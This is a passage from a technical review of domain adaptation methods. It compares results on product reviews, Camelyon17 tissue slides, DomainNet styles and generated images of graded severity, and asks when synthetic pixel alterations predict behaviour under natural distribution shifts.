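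Wiles and colleagues are more optimistic about augmentation than Taori and colleagues, but they measured its benefit differently. They compared accuracy with that of a basic network and, unlike Taori and colleagues, did not subtract the gain that better accuracy on ordinary images would predict. Many of the shifts they tested also involved a known attribute, which makes it easier to find a suitable augmentation.

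### Product reviews

Chen and Bühlmann tested their own methods on a natural shift between categories of Amazon products. The task was to predict a product's rating (1 to 5) from the text of a review. They used the 15 categories with the most reviews, such as office products and digital music, with 14 as sources and one as the target, and 10,000 reviews in each. They turned each review into 482 numbers based on how often it used certain words and word pairs, then fitted linear models.

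DIP, CIP and CIRM did not beat a model trained on the pooled sources, except for one target category. Which of the three did best also depended on the target. On masked digits with label shift, by contrast, CIRM had beaten the pooled model and DIP had done worse.

Chen and Bühlmann then revealed 20, 40 or 60 target ratings and used them to choose among pooling and the three adaptation methods. The chosen method was never worse than pooling and was sometimes better. So adaptation could still help, but the assumptions behind the methods did not predict when it would.

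We can't learn from the reviews how image features behave, because this experiment uses word counts and no pretrained image network. Word counts shift differently from image features, since a word such as "battery" may be common in one category and almost absent from another. The causal direction is also less clear than for digits, because a reviewer's opinion of the product probably affects both the rating and the text. The experiment used a different type of data and a shift that was not controlled, so we can't tell which difference removed the methods' advantage. It does show that a ranking obtained on digits need not hold on other data, even with linear predictors and the same family of methods.

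### Tissue slides

Wu and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they tested the same family of methods on altered digits and on images with uncontrolled shifts. One of their datasets, Camelyon17, contains small patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. The classifier must detect whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Wu and colleagues used three hospitals as sources, a fourth to choose settings, and the fifth as the target.

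They tried two sets of unlabelled target images. The first had 600,000 patches from the target hospital, mostly free of tumour and taken from slides that do not appear in the test. The second was the 85,000 test patches themselves, half of which contain tumour, with their labels hidden. The table gives accuracy in percent and, for the target, the standard deviation over repeated runs. DIP and JointDIP here use all three sources. JointDIP matches features jointly with those found by CIP.

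| Method | Unlabelled target images | Fourth hospital | Target hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled sources | None | 84.9 | 70.3 ± 6.4 |
| IRM | None | 86.2 | 64.2 ± 8.1 |
| Group DRO | None | 85.5 | 68.4 ± 7.3 |
| CIP | None | 87.0 | 71.1 ± 12.5 |
| DIP | 600,000 from other slides | 91.6 | 81.2 ± 8.2 |
| JointDIP | 600,000 from other slides | 91.5 | 82.7 ± 5.2 |
| DIP | 85,000 test patches | 91.0 | 88.7 ± 5.7 |
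| JointDIP | 85,000 test patches | 91.7 | 91.9 ± 3.1 |

Pooling, CIP, DIP and JointDIP rank in the same order as on the digits with a white bar. But over ten runs, chance could produce leads as large as JointDIP's over DIP and CIP's over pooling. DIP's lead over pooling is more convincing, though some of it may come from colour augmentation, which Wu and colleagues used for DIP and JointDIP but not for CIP. Hospitals stain tissue differently, so varying the colours in training could help a lot by itself.

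DIP gained 7.5 points when it used the balanced test patches instead of the larger set. This fits the finding on the digits that matching works less well when class proportions differ. The two sets also come from different slides, so class proportions may not fully explain the gain. Wu and colleagues did not report importance-weighted versions of the methods here, which would have been a natural way to test the class-proportion explanation.

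Even results under one natural shift predicted results under another poorly. IRM did better than pooling at the fourth hospital and worse at the fifth. DIP scored slightly higher with the larger set of unlabelled images at the fourth hospital, but much lower at the fifth.

### Drawings, paintings and photographs

Wu and colleagues' other uncontrolled dataset, DomainNet, has images in six styles. They asked a ResNet-101, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell furniture from mammals. They balanced the two classes in every style, then used each style in turn as the target and the other five as sources. The table gives target accuracy in percent:

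| Target style | Pooled sources | CIP | DIP | JointDIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 89.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 90.0 |
| Infographics | 64.7 | 64.9 | 75.9 | 66.0 |
| Paintings | 81.1 | 79.5 | 80.4 | 86.5 |
| Quick drawings | 69.6 | 70.5 | 71.1 | 74.1 |
| Photographs | 90.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| Sketches | 87.3 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 87.2 |
| Average | 80.5 | 80.3 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

DIP and JointDIP have the same average, but their gains come from different styles. The choice of method hardly matters for clip art, photographs and sketches. DIP's lead on infographics is large but unstable, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points over ten runs. Wu and colleagues suggest that DIP may have learned label-flipping features in some of those runs. They had deliberately caused this failure with the white bar, but here nobody knows which feature would be responsible.

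A gain on altered digits does not always predict a gain under natural shifts. Group DRO beat pooling on the white-bar digits, 90.7% to 88.7%, but did worse than pooling on Camelyon17 and on five of the six DomainNet styles. The white bar's correlation with the label reverses between sources, so giving more weight to the worst source discourages reliance on the bar. On drawings and tissue slides, the worst source may just be the one with the hardest images.

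One can also try to estimate accuracy from the unlabelled target images rather than extrapolate from another dataset. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare a model's predictions with a blend of those predictions and CLIP's. Their estimates were off by 6.5 points on average across natural and synthetic shifts, slightly better than the best earlier method. That error is larger than most of the differences between methods in the table above.

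### Generated images with graded severity

Image generators offer a compromise between altered pixels and uncontrolled photographs. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, to create 14 changes of weather and style at five severities. They began by adjusting the text inputs so that the generated images resembled ImageNet. For each class and each shift, they then trained an adapter, a small set of changes θ_A to the generator's weights θ. The generator runs with the weights

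θ + sθ_A

where s sets the severity. At s = 0 the generator makes the original image, and a larger s adds, for example, more snow. The random starting point stays the same, and the adapter is switched off in the early steps of generation, which determine most of the layout. This keeps the altered image close to the original.

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that the ranking could change with both the type of shift and its severity. Suppose model A's accuracy falls steadily from 90% in light snow to 30% in heavy snow, while model B's falls steadily from 80% to 60%. B has the higher average accuracy across all severities, but A would be the better choice for a place that only gets light snow.

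With graded images, one can also find an image's failure point, the smallest s at which the classifier gets it wrong. Two models with the same average accuracy can have very different failure points. One may fail on a few images at every level, while the other classifies every image correctly until the snow is deep and then fails on most of them at the same level.

Ordinary corruptions and rotations also have severity levels, but the generator adds realism, since its snow can settle on an object and its surroundings. However, nobody specifies exactly which pixels change. Dünkel and colleagues trained each adapter on the difference between a class and the same class in, say, snow, and wanted it to include whatever usually accompanies snow for that class. If the generator associates snow with particular backgrounds, those may appear too, and a failure might then be due to the snow or to the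 background.

Because each class has its own adapter, the change also depends on the label. Even if every image of a class moved by the same vector in feature space, different classes could move by different vectors, so there is no reason to expect a mean shift. A fixed mask can also move classes differently, but the experimenter knows that every class received the same mask.

A strong setting can destroy the object in an image. To remove such images, Dünkel and colleagues ran four checks based on CLIP and DINOv2 features and discarded any image that two checks flagged. On images that people had labelled, this filter caught 88% of those that no longer showed the right class and wrongly discarded 12% of the valid ones. If 200 of 1,000 generated images had lost their class, the filter would leave 24 of them and 704 valid images, so about 3% of the remaining labels would be wrong. The discarded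 valid images may be a bigger problem if they are the hardest to classify, because removing them makes every classifier look better. The filter may also favour classifiers built on CLIP or DINOv2, since it tends to keep images that those networks still recognise.

The generated images differ from photographs even without a shift. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 74% of the unshifted generated images correctly, compared with 68% when Stable Diffusion generated them from a plain description of the class. Accuracy on generated images with snow therefore depends on both the snow and the generator, and comparing it with accuracy on the unshifted generated images removes only part of the generator's effect.

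### Using altered pixels to refute a mechanism

The best argument for simple pixel edits is that they let experimenters control the conditions and so build counterexamples, whether or not the results predict accuracy under natural shifts. Many claims about methods have the form "this method works whenever these conditions hold", and a single counterexample refutes such a claim.

For example, the results with black borders show that replacing normalisation statistics does not always help when an alteration covers the same part of every image and is unrelated to the label. This is true however rare such borders are in practice. The results with the white bar also show that distribution matching can be unsafe even when class proportions are equal. A failure on Camelyon17 or the Amazon reviews could not have shown either point, because too many things changed at once.

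If a theorem assumes a mean shift and a mask causes a different kind of shift, a method's failure on masked digits does not refute the theorem, but it does count against the further claim that a mean shift approximates the effect of masks well enough. Success on altered pixels is even weaker evidence, because the method may depend on some feature of the alteration that natural shifts lack.

Taori and colleagues provide the main evidence against using corruptions to predict behaviour under natural shifts, but they say they don't want researchers to stop studying synthetic shifts. They give the example of adversarial attacks, which are a security problem whether or not they resemble any natural shift.

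Pixel edits can also test an explanation for a result on natural images. For example, DIP's gain on Camelyon17 may come from correcting differences in staining. A researcher could test this by recolouring the source slides to match the target hospital's stain without changing the tissue structure. If staining is the main explanation, most of DIP's advantage over pooling should disappear.
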